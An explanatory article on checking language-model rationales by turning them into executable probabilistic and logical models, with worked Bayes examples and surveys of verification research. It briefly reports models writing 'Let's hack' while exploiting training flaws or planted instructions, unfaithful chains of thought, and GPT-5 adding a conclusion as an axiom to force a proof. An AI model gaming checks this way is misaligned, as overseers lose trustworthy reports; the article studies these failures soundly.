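# Turning a language model's verbal reasoning into executable probabilistic models to check it

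## Rationales, stated answers and executable models

A large language model can answer a question and give reasons that do not support its answer. One way to check the reasons is to translate them into an executable probabilistic model, run it, and compare the result with the language model's answer. The written reasons are the *rationale*, whether the language model wrote them before or after the answer. The *stated answer* is the answer, choice or probability that the language model itself gives. The *extracted model* is the calculation produced from the rationale, and the *translator* is the person or program that produces it, often a second language model.

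### Chains of thought and their auditors

A rationale that comes before the answer is usually called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the term for a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to a final answer. They put eight worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example first states that two cans of three make six balls, then adds five and six to get eleven. With such examples, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Wei and colleagues described the text as an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but acknowledged that nobody could yet fully characterise the computation behind an answer.

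Since 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models" to write out their reasoning unprompted, sometimes at great length. The training mostly rewards the final answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, cite the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, which scored the correctness and format of answers and ignored the content of the reasoning. Such a reward favours text that helps the model reach right answers, even if the argument is unsound. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw reasoning private, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), so an outside auditor has to work from a summary or from the reasons in the visible answer.

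People want to read models' chains of thought because doing so has exposed misbehavior. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report that models which exploit a flaw in their training, or obey a malicious instruction planted on a website, often write openly that they are doing so ("Let's hack"). They also argue that a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, can pass information from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text it has already produced, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the chain of thought. This argument applies only to hard tasks, and even there they call the chains incomplete representations. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also notes that hints and biased prompts can change an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning.

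Most of this monitoring looks for signs of misconduct, such as deception or cheating on a task. The audit by executable model measures only how much the stated reasons, taken as given, support the answer.

### Making the reasons run

In *Why Model?*, a lecture on computer simulation, Epstein (2008) argued that anyone who ventures a projection is already running a model, usually an implicit one with hidden assumptions and unknown consequences. Writing the model down lets other people replicate the result, see what the assumptions entail, and vary them to find out which ones matter. A prose rationale makes the model only partly explicit, since it states some of the assumptions but nobody has computed what follows from them.

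Take an invented case. A user asks a language model whether a software project will ship by its deadline. The model writes:

> Six in ten such projects ship on time. A lead engineer left, which is twice as common in projects that slip. The beta went well, which is three times as common in projects that ship on time.

(A beta is a trial release to outside users.) The stated answer is 55%, which looks reasonable given one reason for, one against, and a base rate slightly above that figure. Whether it follows from the rationale is easiest to check using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The base rate of six in ten gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in favour of shipping. These are the *prior odds*, the odds before considering the evidence about this project.

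Each piece of evidence then enters through its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The good beta has a ratio of 3. The departure is twice as common in projects that slip, so its ratio in favour of shipping is 1/2. The rule for combining them is the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

P(ship | evidence) / P(slip | evidence) = [P(ship) / P(slip)] × [P(evidence | ship) / P(evidence | slip)]

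Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains why this form is more convenient than the usual form of Bayes' theorem, which divides by the overall probability of the evidence. That probability is often very hard to assess, but it cancels when one divides the formula for "ship" by the formula for "slip".

| Step | Multiply by | Odds of shipping | Probability |
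|---|---|---|---|
| Six in ten ship on time | | 1.5 | 60% |
| A lead engineer left | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The beta went well | 3 | 2.25 | 69% |

Odds convert to a probability when divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 2.25 give 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. The reasons as written therefore support a probability 14 percentage points above the stated answer of 55%. The gap may come from the translation, from something the rationale left out or from the way the model arrived at 55%, and the arithmetic alone is not enough to determine which.

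Multiplying the two ratios assumes *conditional independence*, which is not stated in the rationale. Among projects that ship, the departure of a lead engineer must make a good beta neither more nor less likely, and the same must hold among projects that slip. Counting projects shows where this assumption enters. Of 1,000 projects, 600 ship and 400 slip. Suppose a lead engineer leaves 20% of the projects that ship and 40% of those that slip, which makes 120 and 160 projects. Suppose also that the beta goes well in 60% of projects that ship and 20% of those that slip. Then 72 of the 120 and 32 of the 160 have a good beta, and 72 out of 104 is again 69%. (The departure and beta percentages are made up, but any others in the same ratios give the same result.) This calculation applies the 60% and 20%, which are rates for all projects that ship or slip, to projects that have lost a lead engineer.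 If the engineers who leave tend to be the ones who ran the beta, the factor of 3 may be wrong for these projects.

A Bayesian network makes such assumptions visible. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, describes it as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows are dependencies, with no path leading back to its start. Each variable carries a set of probabilities conditional on its parents, the variables that point to it. Pearl's example runs from the season, through rain and a sprinkler, to wet pavement and from there to slippery pavement. No arrow joins the season directly to slipperiness, because its influence passes through the intermediate variables. The project needs three nodes: the outcome, the departure and the beta. Arrows go from the outcome to each of the other two, and the missing arrow between departure and beta is the independence assumption. The whole network then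 amounts to one product:

P(outcome, departure, beta) = P(outcome) × P(departure | outcome) × P(beta | outcome)

The arrow runs from the outcome to the departure, even though the departure happened earlier and may have caused the delay, because the rationale gives numbers for how often engineers leave projects that slip and projects that ship. This is good enough for updating on the news that an engineer has left. It would be a poor guide to what happens if a manager persuades the engineer to stay, because Pearl distinguishes observing a variable from setting it, and calculating the effect of setting it depends on getting the causes right.

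Once the model runs, a user can change its inputs and recompute the answer, which prose does not allow. The odds would be 4.5 (82%) without the departure and 0.75 (43%) without the beta. The base rate can also be an interval, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends when the prior ratio has no precise value. If the prior odds lie between 1 and 2, the posterior odds lie between 1.5 and 3, or 60% to 75%. More complex arguments call for a *probabilistic program*, which makes random choices and lets a user condition on evidence and query the probability of an outcome.

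### Plausible, correct, consistent, faithful

Calling a rationale "good reasoning" can mean at least four things, and a rationale can have some of these qualities without the others.

A rationale is *plausible* if it convinces its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge finds the explanation convincing and assumes it describes how the program reached its prediction. If that assumption is wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

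A rationale is *correct* if its premises are true and its steps are valid, and a right answer does not guarantee this. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems, for which a checker can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, two separate quantities equal 21. A solution that adds the wrong one still gets the right total, but the checker rejects the step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and more than half of those invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. These were 124-million-parameter models working outside the range of their training, so the rate is weak evidence about current commercial systems. The result does show that a model can reach right answers through invalid reasoning even when all its training examples are valid.

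A rationale is *consistent* with its answer if the answer follows from it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues describe an inconsistent case in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a model a multiple-choice question about the share of a population that owned at least four televisions, planted a wrong percentage in its reasoning, and let it continue. The model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%. A rationale can be consistent with its answer even if its premises are false. If 6% had been an option, choosing it would have been consistent but wrong.

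*Faithfulness* is how accurately the rationale describes the process that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku followed two parallel paths as it added 36 and 59, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation is plausible and the arithmetic is correct, but the model didn't do the sum that way. By contrast, on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the written reasoning included the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and Anthropic's researchers found that step represented inside the model.

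Jacovi and Goldberg advise asking how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. An explanation simplifies the process it explains, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find such an input.

### Three relations, two of them open to inspection

The audit connects the rationale, the extracted model, the stated answer and the language model's internal process. Three relations among them need separate tests.

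*Translation fidelity* is how well the extracted model captures the reasoning stated in the rationale. Both are written down, so readers can compare them. For example, a translator who misreads "twice as common in projects that slip" as a factor of 2 in favour of shipping gets odds of 9 and a probability of 90%. A second reader can catch the error by rereading the sentence. Vaguer rationales require more judgement, and even with this very explicit one, the translator had to supply the independence assumption.

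Whether the extracted model yields the stated answer is the easiest thing to observe, because it takes only a run and a comparison. The auditor fixes a tolerance beforehand, calls agreement within it a *match* and anything else a *mismatch*. With a tolerance of five points, 69% against 55% is a mismatch. (Jacovi and Goldberg use the word "fidelity" for something close to this: how often an explanation that is itself a working model reproduces the decisions of the original. Translation fidelity is a different thing.)

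Faithfulness is the relation between the rationale and the process behind the answer, and only the rationale is observable here. The extracted model does not reveal the process. Pearl remarks that a Bayesian network models the environment, not the reasoning process. The three-node network describes software projects, and it would be the same whether the language model had weighed all three reasons or had settled on 55% first and found reasons afterwards.

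Lanham and colleagues point out that a model produces its reasoning before its answer, but that this order does not make the reasoning a cause of the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) illustrates this with a toy problem. A small model is given an expression such as 2 × 9 − 19, writes the intermediate step 18 − 19, and then gives the result. It could compute the result from the intermediate step or directly from the original expression. Both routes produce identical text when every step is right, so the text does not show which one the model used.

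Careful reading does not fully reveal which steps in a chain of thought affect the answer either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took chains of thought from small open models and restarted them many times from each step to see how often the model still reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps were similar remarks that there might be an error somewhere, but the first did not change the chance of reaching that answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that judged each step's importance from the text alone beat a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by measurement noise.

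Evidence about how a model reached its answer therefore has to come from looking inside the network or from *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to the input, the rationale or an intermediate structure. Lanham and colleagues intervened by cutting chains of thought short and asking the model for its answer. On some sets of science questions the full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. Looking inside the network is slower, because researchers using Anthropic's 2025 method needed a few hours to understand what it showed for a prompt of a few dozen words. Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

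## Extracting the argument from the prose

The translator starts from the rationale as written. Before computing what the rationale supports, the translator has to decide which sentences make claims, which claims are reasons for others, and what the writer left out.

### From sentences to a graph

In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a widely taught scheme that divides an argument into six parts. A *claim* rests on *data*, and a *warrant* is the general rule that justifies the step from the data to the claim. *Backing* supports the warrant, a *qualifier* such as "probably" limits the force of the claim, and a *rebuttal* is a condition under which the step fails. In the project example, the claim is that the project will ship on time, and one datum is that the beta went well. The warrant is that good betas are three times as common in projects that ship, and the stated answer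 of 55% acts as the qualifier. The rationale has no backing, such as records of past projects, and no rebuttal. It does state its warrants, whereas most writers would put only "the beta went well, so it should ship" and leave the reader to infer the rule.

*Argument mining* is the automatic extraction of such structures. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tests for language models, describes the traditional sequence: split the text into argumentative units, decide which units are related, and classify each relation, usually as support or attack. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) does this with a series of prompts to a language model. The model lists the components, identifies the main conclusion and finds the components that support or attack it. It then repeats the last step for each of those components. The result is a directed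 graph without cycles, because a premise that rested on its own conclusion would give no independent support.

Some relations in such a graph affect the arithmetic later. *Linked* premises support a conclusion only jointly, while *convergent* premises each give a separate reason. "The beta went well" and "good betas are three times as common in projects that ship" are linked, and together they yield one likelihood ratio. A translator who treated them as separate reasons would count the beta twice. An *undercut* is an objection to the step from a premise to a conclusion. Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate it with the argument that the lawn is wet, so it rained. Someone who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but explains it differently. In the project example, "the beta testers were friends of the team" would be an undercut, and it should shrink the beta's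 factor of 3 towards 1. If the translator entered it as separate evidence against shipping, it could push the odds below 0.75, their value without the beta.

An argument graph still has to be converted into a Bayesian network. Both are directed graphs without loops, but the argument graph's arrows run from reasons to conclusions, while those in the project's network run from the outcome to the evidence.

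Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook whose author had diagrammed them. It identified the main conclusion with 92.5% accuracy and the links between premises and conclusions with 80.6%, counting only arguments in which at least two components matched the author's. On a standard collection of student essays, which are much longer, it scored 0.4 out of 100 for finding links, compared with 55.7 for an earlier, specially trained system. The benchmark counts only text that exactly matches what the annotators selected, so much of the low score reflects disagreement about where a claim begins and ends. Given the annotators' components, the system scored 22.9. On biomedical abstracts, again given the annotators' components, it scored 51.5, compared with 39.7 for the earlier system, which had to find the components itself.

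Repeated runs also gave noticeably different graphs for the same text, so a single extraction is weak evidence of what a rationale contains. Fine-tuned models now lead on the standard collections, according to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), but their output also needs checking because it is hard to trace why they assigned a particular relation.

*Argument reconstruction* goes further than mining by rewriting the argument, filling its gaps and putting it into a form that a theorem prover can test. Betz and Richardson (2021), in *DeepA2*, trained a 770-million-parameter language model to do this. They want a reconstruction to be a good argument (valid, not circular, without unnecessary premises) and to account for the text, but these standards can conflict. In one of their examples, the source text says that if an animal is not like us, there is "no reason for performing the experiment",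 while the corresponding premise in the reconstruction is that performing it would be wrong. The argument is valid only with this stronger claim.

About 70% of the reconstructions that Betz and Richardson's model produced from synthetic test texts were logically valid. They also tried 16 different sequences of steps, some of which reread the text in light of a first reconstruction. For almost every text, at least one sequence produced a valid reconstruction. A model given that many attempts will nearly always find a valid reconstruction, whether or not it is the best one for the text.

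### Checking each step with a solver

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues found that ChatGPT was much better at judging whether a chain of thought was sound when it saw one step at a time, with only the premises that the step used. When they simply asked it to judge each chain as a whole, in sets where half the chains were flawed, it accepted nearly all of them and caught only 2% to 6% of the flawed ones.

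*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) also goes step by step, but uses a logic solver to check each step. VeriCoT takes a chain of thought, its question and any source document. A language model translates each step into a formula of first-order logic, which expresses statements about objects and their properties with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The solver, Z3, then compares the new formula with those already established. To test whether the step follows, it looks for a situation in which the established formulas are true and the new one is false. If there is none, the established formulas *entail* the new one. To test for contradiction, it looks for a situation in which the new and established formulas are all true. If there is none, the step contradicts what was established.

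Many steps pass the contradiction test but do not follow from what came before. For these, VeriCoT prompts the language model for supporting premises from the question, the document or common sense. It translates the premises into formulas too, discards any that conflict with the established ones, and tests the step again. In Feng and colleagues' example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023, and the document says that a child qualifies if under 21 and living with a parent.

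| Step in the chain | Formula | Source of support |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The context given with the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | Common sense: age is at most the current year minus the birth year |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x) | The document's broader rule for children under 21 |
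| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(charlie) | The earlier steps |

VeriCoT gives a failed step one of three labels. The step is a *contradiction* if the established formulas rule it out, *ungrounded* if VeriCoT finds no acceptable premises that would entail it, and *untranslatable* if the language model cannot express it in the supported logic. The label can depend on small details of translation. Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had put Charlie at "at most 15", the solver would report a contradiction. A reader takes the birth year to mean that Charlie is 17 or 18, but the formula sets only an upper limit of 18. That limit allows an age of 14, so "at most 15" would be ungrounded, not a contradiction.

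Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and questions about tax law.

| Test set | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers overall | Passed with no premises supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 2.9% |
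| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 0.6% |

Passing the check is good evidence that the answer is right on the puzzles, but weak evidence in biomedicine. Failing is poor evidence that the answer is wrong, since these figures imply that about 79% of the tax-law chains that failed still reached the right answer. The most common failure was an ungrounded step. When the researchers returned failed chains to the model with the solver's findings and asked for a revision, the pass rate on the puzzles rose to 60.1%, but accuracy fell slightly to 74.1%. An auditor should treat such a revision as a new rationale, because the model wrote it after the original answer to satisfy the check.

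The solver guarantees only that a formula follows from other formulas. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may mistranslate a step or supply a bad premise. They had a language model review the supplied premises, and it rated 84% to 93% of the commonsense ones acceptable but only 77% to 81% necessary.

First-order logic is also a poor fit for a rationale like the one about the software project, because facts about how often projects ship don't entail that this one will. A solver could prove the conclusion only if the translator added a rule without exceptions, such as "every project with a good beta ships", but the rationale implies that some projects with good betas slip. A translation needs weights to represent reasons that count for or against a claim without settling it.

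### Weighing arguments for and against

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArgLLMs, a method that computes a verdict on a claim from weighted arguments. A language model is prompted for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. In a deeper version, the model also generates a supporting and an attacking argument for each of those. In response to a second prompt, the model rates how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%, and this rating becomes the argument's *base score*. The result is a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, a set of arguments with base scores, joined by relations of support and attack. A fixed rule then computes the claim's *strength*, and the system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5. ArgLLMs generate new arguments, but an auditor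 could use the arguments from an existing rationale instead.

The rule in the main experiments is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It first combines the strengths of the supporters, s₁ to sₙ, into one number:

v_s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

The attackers' strengths combine in the same way into v_a, and a side with no arguments gets 0. If v₀ is the claim's own base score, then:

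strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(v_s − v_a) if v_s ≥ v_a

strength = v₀ − v₀(v_a − v_s) if v_a > v_s

A surplus of support moves the claim's strength that fraction of the way from its base score to 1, and a surplus of attack moves it towards 0 in the same way. A claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6 has a surplus of support of 0.2, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A second supporter, at 0.5, would raise the combined support, v_s, to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the strength to 0.65. In a deeper tree, the calculation starts with the outermost arguments and works inwards.

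The base scores rate how compelling each argument is. They aren't likelihood ratios, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the claim is true. The rule also doesn't combine evidence as probabilities do, because its result can depend on the order in which arguments are added. Suppose we add the same two arguments one at a time, using the first result as the base score for the second calculation. The supporter raises the claim from 0.5 to 0.9, and the attacker then lowers it to 0.36. In the opposite order, the claim falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.84. Multiplying the project's odds by 1/2 and by 3, however, gives 2.25 in either order.

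The strength also depends on which of several reasonable rules is used to calculate it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes DF-QuAD and its alternatives. One alternative, the quadratic energy rule, adds the strengths of supporters, subtracts those of attackers, then damps small differences. The scores that give 0.6 under DF-QuAD give about 0.52 under this rule.

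In the project example, the same sentences can match or contradict the stated 55%, depending on how the translator rates the arguments. The base rate supplies a base score of 0.6, but "three times as common" does not determine a rating for the beta. If the translator rates the beta 0.8 and the departure 0.6, DF-QuAD gives 0.68, which is close to the 69% from Bayes' theorem and does not match the stated 55%. If the translator rates both 0.7, the claim stays at 0.60, which is within five points of 55% and counts as a match.

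Freedman and colleagues compared ArgLLMs with chain-of-thought prompting and with asking the model directly for its confidence in a claim. Half of the claims were true. The table gives accuracy for the version of ArgLLMs with one supporter and one attacker.

| Claims and model | Chain of thought | Confidence alone | ArgLLM, model scores the claim | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
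| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 79% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 74% | 74% | 66% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o mini | 72% | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 83% | 74% |

ArgLLMs are about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting when the model also gives the claim itself a base score. But that score is already an answer to the question, and adding the arguments raised accuracy by at most two points. When the claim starts at 0.5, so that only the arguments count, accuracy is five to eleven points below chain of thought. Freedman and colleagues' example also depends mostly on the base score. The claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works has a supporting argument scored 0.85, an attacking argument scored 0.70 and a final strength of 0.75. If the claim started at 0.5, those two arguments would raise it only to 0.575, so the model must have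 given the claim itself a base score of about 0.7.

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with more arguments. Three small models each wrote a tree of arguments, the system merged the trees, and GPT-4o mini scored the result. Letting GPT-4o mini score the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by about 13 points on average. The best-performing setup then reached 84%, 80% and 73% on the three sets of claims, against 80%, 79% and 76% for GPT-4o mini on its own. An auditor who wants to know what the arguments support should start the claim at 0.5, or at a base rate that the rationale gives, because a score from the model reintroduces its stated answer.

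ArgLLMs have the advantage that users can see and change the inputs. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength. In one case, lowering the base score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict from "false" to "true". But the same freedom makes it easy to adjust the model until it matches a chosen answer. Yin and colleagues provide an algorithm that iteratively adjusts the weights on the links towards whatever strength the user wants for a claim. They intend it for purposes such as fitting film recommendations to a viewer's taste, but in an audit it would fit the extracted model to the stated answer.

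### Unstated premises

A translator who may add premises has still more freedom. Most everyday arguments are *enthymemes*, meaning arguments with missing parts. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example "the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella". If r is the forecast and u is the advice, r alone does not entail u, but r together with "if r then u" does.

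This repair works for any two statements. From "the weather report predicts rain" and "if the weather report predicts rain, you should sell your house", it follows that you should sell your house. Feng and Hunter's prompt uses this flexibility to ask a language model for one chain of premises leading from the forecast to the claim, and another leading from the same forecast to a neutral or contradictory conclusion. In a sequel, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), they tell the model whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim and ask for the steps that would establish that relation. This is reasonable when a human annotator has already settled the relation, but an auditor is still trying to find out what the relation is.

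Validity alone therefore can't determine which premises to add. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats entailment as "only a mechanical completeness check". It instead limits what an annotator may add by using argumentation schemes, recognised patterns of inference such as the appeal to expert opinion.

#### The case for charity

Philosophers who reconstruct arguments follow a *principle of charity*, which Betz and Richardson describe as looking for an interpretation that is as strong and plausible as possible. Writers leave out what their readers already know. Ling and colleagues mention a problem that asks how many apples someone eats in November at four a day. A solution that multiplies four by 30 without stating that November has 30 days is not defective. VeriCoT's pass rates of 0.6% to 3.3% without supplied premises suggest that a translator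 who refused to add such facts would reject nearly every rationale, so a mismatch would reveal little about the quality of the reasoning.

#### The case for literal translation

The audit is supposed to measure what the stated reasons support, but a charitable translator can hide the faults it should detect. Betz and Richardson, for example, trained their model to turn every text into a valid argument, even when the original argument is plainly fallacious.

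Translators can also make such repairs when told not to. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' linear-algebra proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Experts found that the translation misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix. Lean could not process the flawed statement, so the language model revised the statement until Lean could, and in doing so corrected the mistake, even though its prompt had told it to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong. This is a serious problem for an auditor, because the translation is least reliable on the incorrect steps that the audit is meant to find.

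*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested for versions of the same problem that look deliberate. The researchers asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models, to translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them. When a model did both in one pass, it usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even when prompts encouraged forcing. This is evidence against the claim that models routinely cheat, although the detection methods missed some errors. But when the researchers kept the translation fixed and requested the proof separately, GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 cases. Of the 105 they analysed, 59 added the conclusion itself as a premise.

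In one of their problems, a premise says that someone won at a certain place, and the conclusion is that they won at the event held there. The argument is missing a rule that whoever won at the place won at the event. GPT-5 translated the premise literally, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "won at the place" as "won at the event", which made the premise identical to the conclusion, and answered "true". Comparing the premises before and after the proof reveals GPT-5's added axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's change, which happened during translation.

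#### What each would add to the project example

A strictly literal translator could not compute an answer for the software project. Of the 1,000 projects from before, 600 shipped. Of those, 120 lost a lead engineer and 360 had a good beta, but the rationale does not give the number that had both. It could be anything from 0 to 120, and among the 400 projects that slipped, it could be anything from 0 to 80. Depending on these overlaps, the probability that a project with both ships could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A literal translation therefore has to add assumptions, but it should add only standard defaults, chosen in advance and applied to every rationale. Here the default is conditional independence, and the result is 69%.

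A charitable translator would notice the stated answer of 55% and look for something the language model might have had in mind. The size of the gap is easy to compute. The missing factor is the stated odds divided by the computed odds, or (0.55 / 0.45) / 2.25, which is about 0.54. Several premises could supply it:

| Premise added | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who left ran the beta, so its success means less | The beta's ratio falls from 3 to 1.63 | 55% |
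| This project is harder than most | The base rate falls from 60% to 45% | 55% |
| The team has a new supplier, which is 1.85 times as common in projects that slip | A further ratio of 0.54 | 55% |

Any of these premises could be true, but the rationale contains none of them. The translator could match a stated answer of 90% the same way, by adding an unmentioned advantage that is four times as common in projects that ship. If the translator can choose premises after seeing the stated answer, it can always match any answer between 0% and 100%, so a match carries no information. This is one reason to hide the stated answer from the translator.

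A reasonable compromise is to interpret the wording charitably but take the stated strength of each reason literally. The translator may add that November has 30 days, or that "the beta" was this project's beta, but may not add a new reason or change the strength of an existing one. Where a charitable reading seems compelling, the auditor can run both the literal and charitable versions and report them separately, listing every added premise beside its source, as VeriCoT does. The report on the project would then give 69% from the stated reasons and 55% if the departed engineer ran the beta, a premise that someone who knows the project can check.

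Automatic checks can catch some bad additions. A program can reject a premise that repeats the conclusion. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a system that tests for contradictory premises, from which a prover could derive anything, by replacing the conclusion with "False" and checking whether the prover can still prove it. The system also has a language model look for rules that are too broad, such as "all animals are mammals", which may complete a proof but are false.

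The amount of repair an argument needs also gives evidence about whether it is valid. Betz and Richardson applied their model to arguments already known to be valid or invalid. The original argument tended to be valid when different sequences of steps gave reconstructions that agreed, and invalid when they disagreed. Simple classifiers trained on signs like these were about 10% more accurate than chance at telling whether the conclusion followed, so the signs can help flag a doubtful argument but are too weak to settle whether it is valid.

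## Putting numbers on verbal judgements

The rationale about the software project states its own numbers, which few rationales do. A language model would more often write something like this:

> Most such projects ship on time. Losing a lead engineer is a bad sign, but the beta went well, and that is a strong sign.

The structure is still a base rate and two pieces of evidence, but the translator now has to find the prior odds and both likelihood ratios. These numbers can come from four sources, and the source determines what we test by comparing the computed answer with the stated one.

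### Four sources of numbers

The translator can read some numbers from the text. "Three times as common" gives a likelihood ratio of 3, while "most" gives only a lower limit of 50%. For a word such as "likely", the translator needs a dictionary that turns phrases into probabilities. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, relies on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". If the auditor chooses the dictionary in advance, the comparison still tests whether the reasons as written support the stated answer.

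The auditor can also ask the language model that wrote the rationale how often betas go well in projects that ship and in projects that slip. The replies are new output, not part of the rationale, so a mismatch shows that the model's separate judgements are inconsistent with its overall answer. Either could be wrong. The auditor should ask in a fresh conversation, because if the earlier answer is in the context, the model may give numbers that lead to it.

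Another language model, or a set of records, can supply the numbers instead. Suppose a company's records show that good betas are only 1.2 times as common among its projects that ship. An extracted model with that ratio estimates what the evidence is worth at that company. A mismatch may mean that the language model overrates betas, even if its answer follows from what it believes about them. (A dictionary of phrases also rests on outside data, but those data concern what people mean by a phrase and have nothing to do with software projects.)

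The last option is to choose numbers that reproduce the stated answer. The match is then guaranteed and carries no information, as it is when premises are chosen to fit the answer. But a reader can still judge whether the fitted numbers suit the words. For example, if the prior odds are 1.5 and the departure halves them, a good beta has to raise the odds by a factor of only 1.63 to reach 55%, which seems low for "a strong sign".

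### What people mean by "likely"

Intelligence analysts have faced this problem too. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 CIA essay, Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent put them at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

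Kent and a colleague responded with a chart of five phrases, each with a central value and a margin:

| Phrase | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent gave "possible" no number. He wanted to reserve it for events that could happen but whose chances nobody could estimate.

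Later surveys confirm that readers differ widely. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) asked 924 people for a lowest, best and highest value for probability phrases in sentences from US intelligence reports. The average best estimate was 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely", with standard deviations of about 13 and 21 points. Wintle and colleagues compare these results with an earlier study that used sentences from climate reports and found averages of 54% and 44%.

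Context explains some of this variation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people gave the same phrase a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. Context affects language models too. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, GPT-4 interpreted "low risk" as an 85% chance that an investment would rise in value and a 10% chance that a drug would cause a headache. Both readings are sensible, so a dictionary with one number for "low risk" would get at least one of them wrong.

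### How language models read the same words

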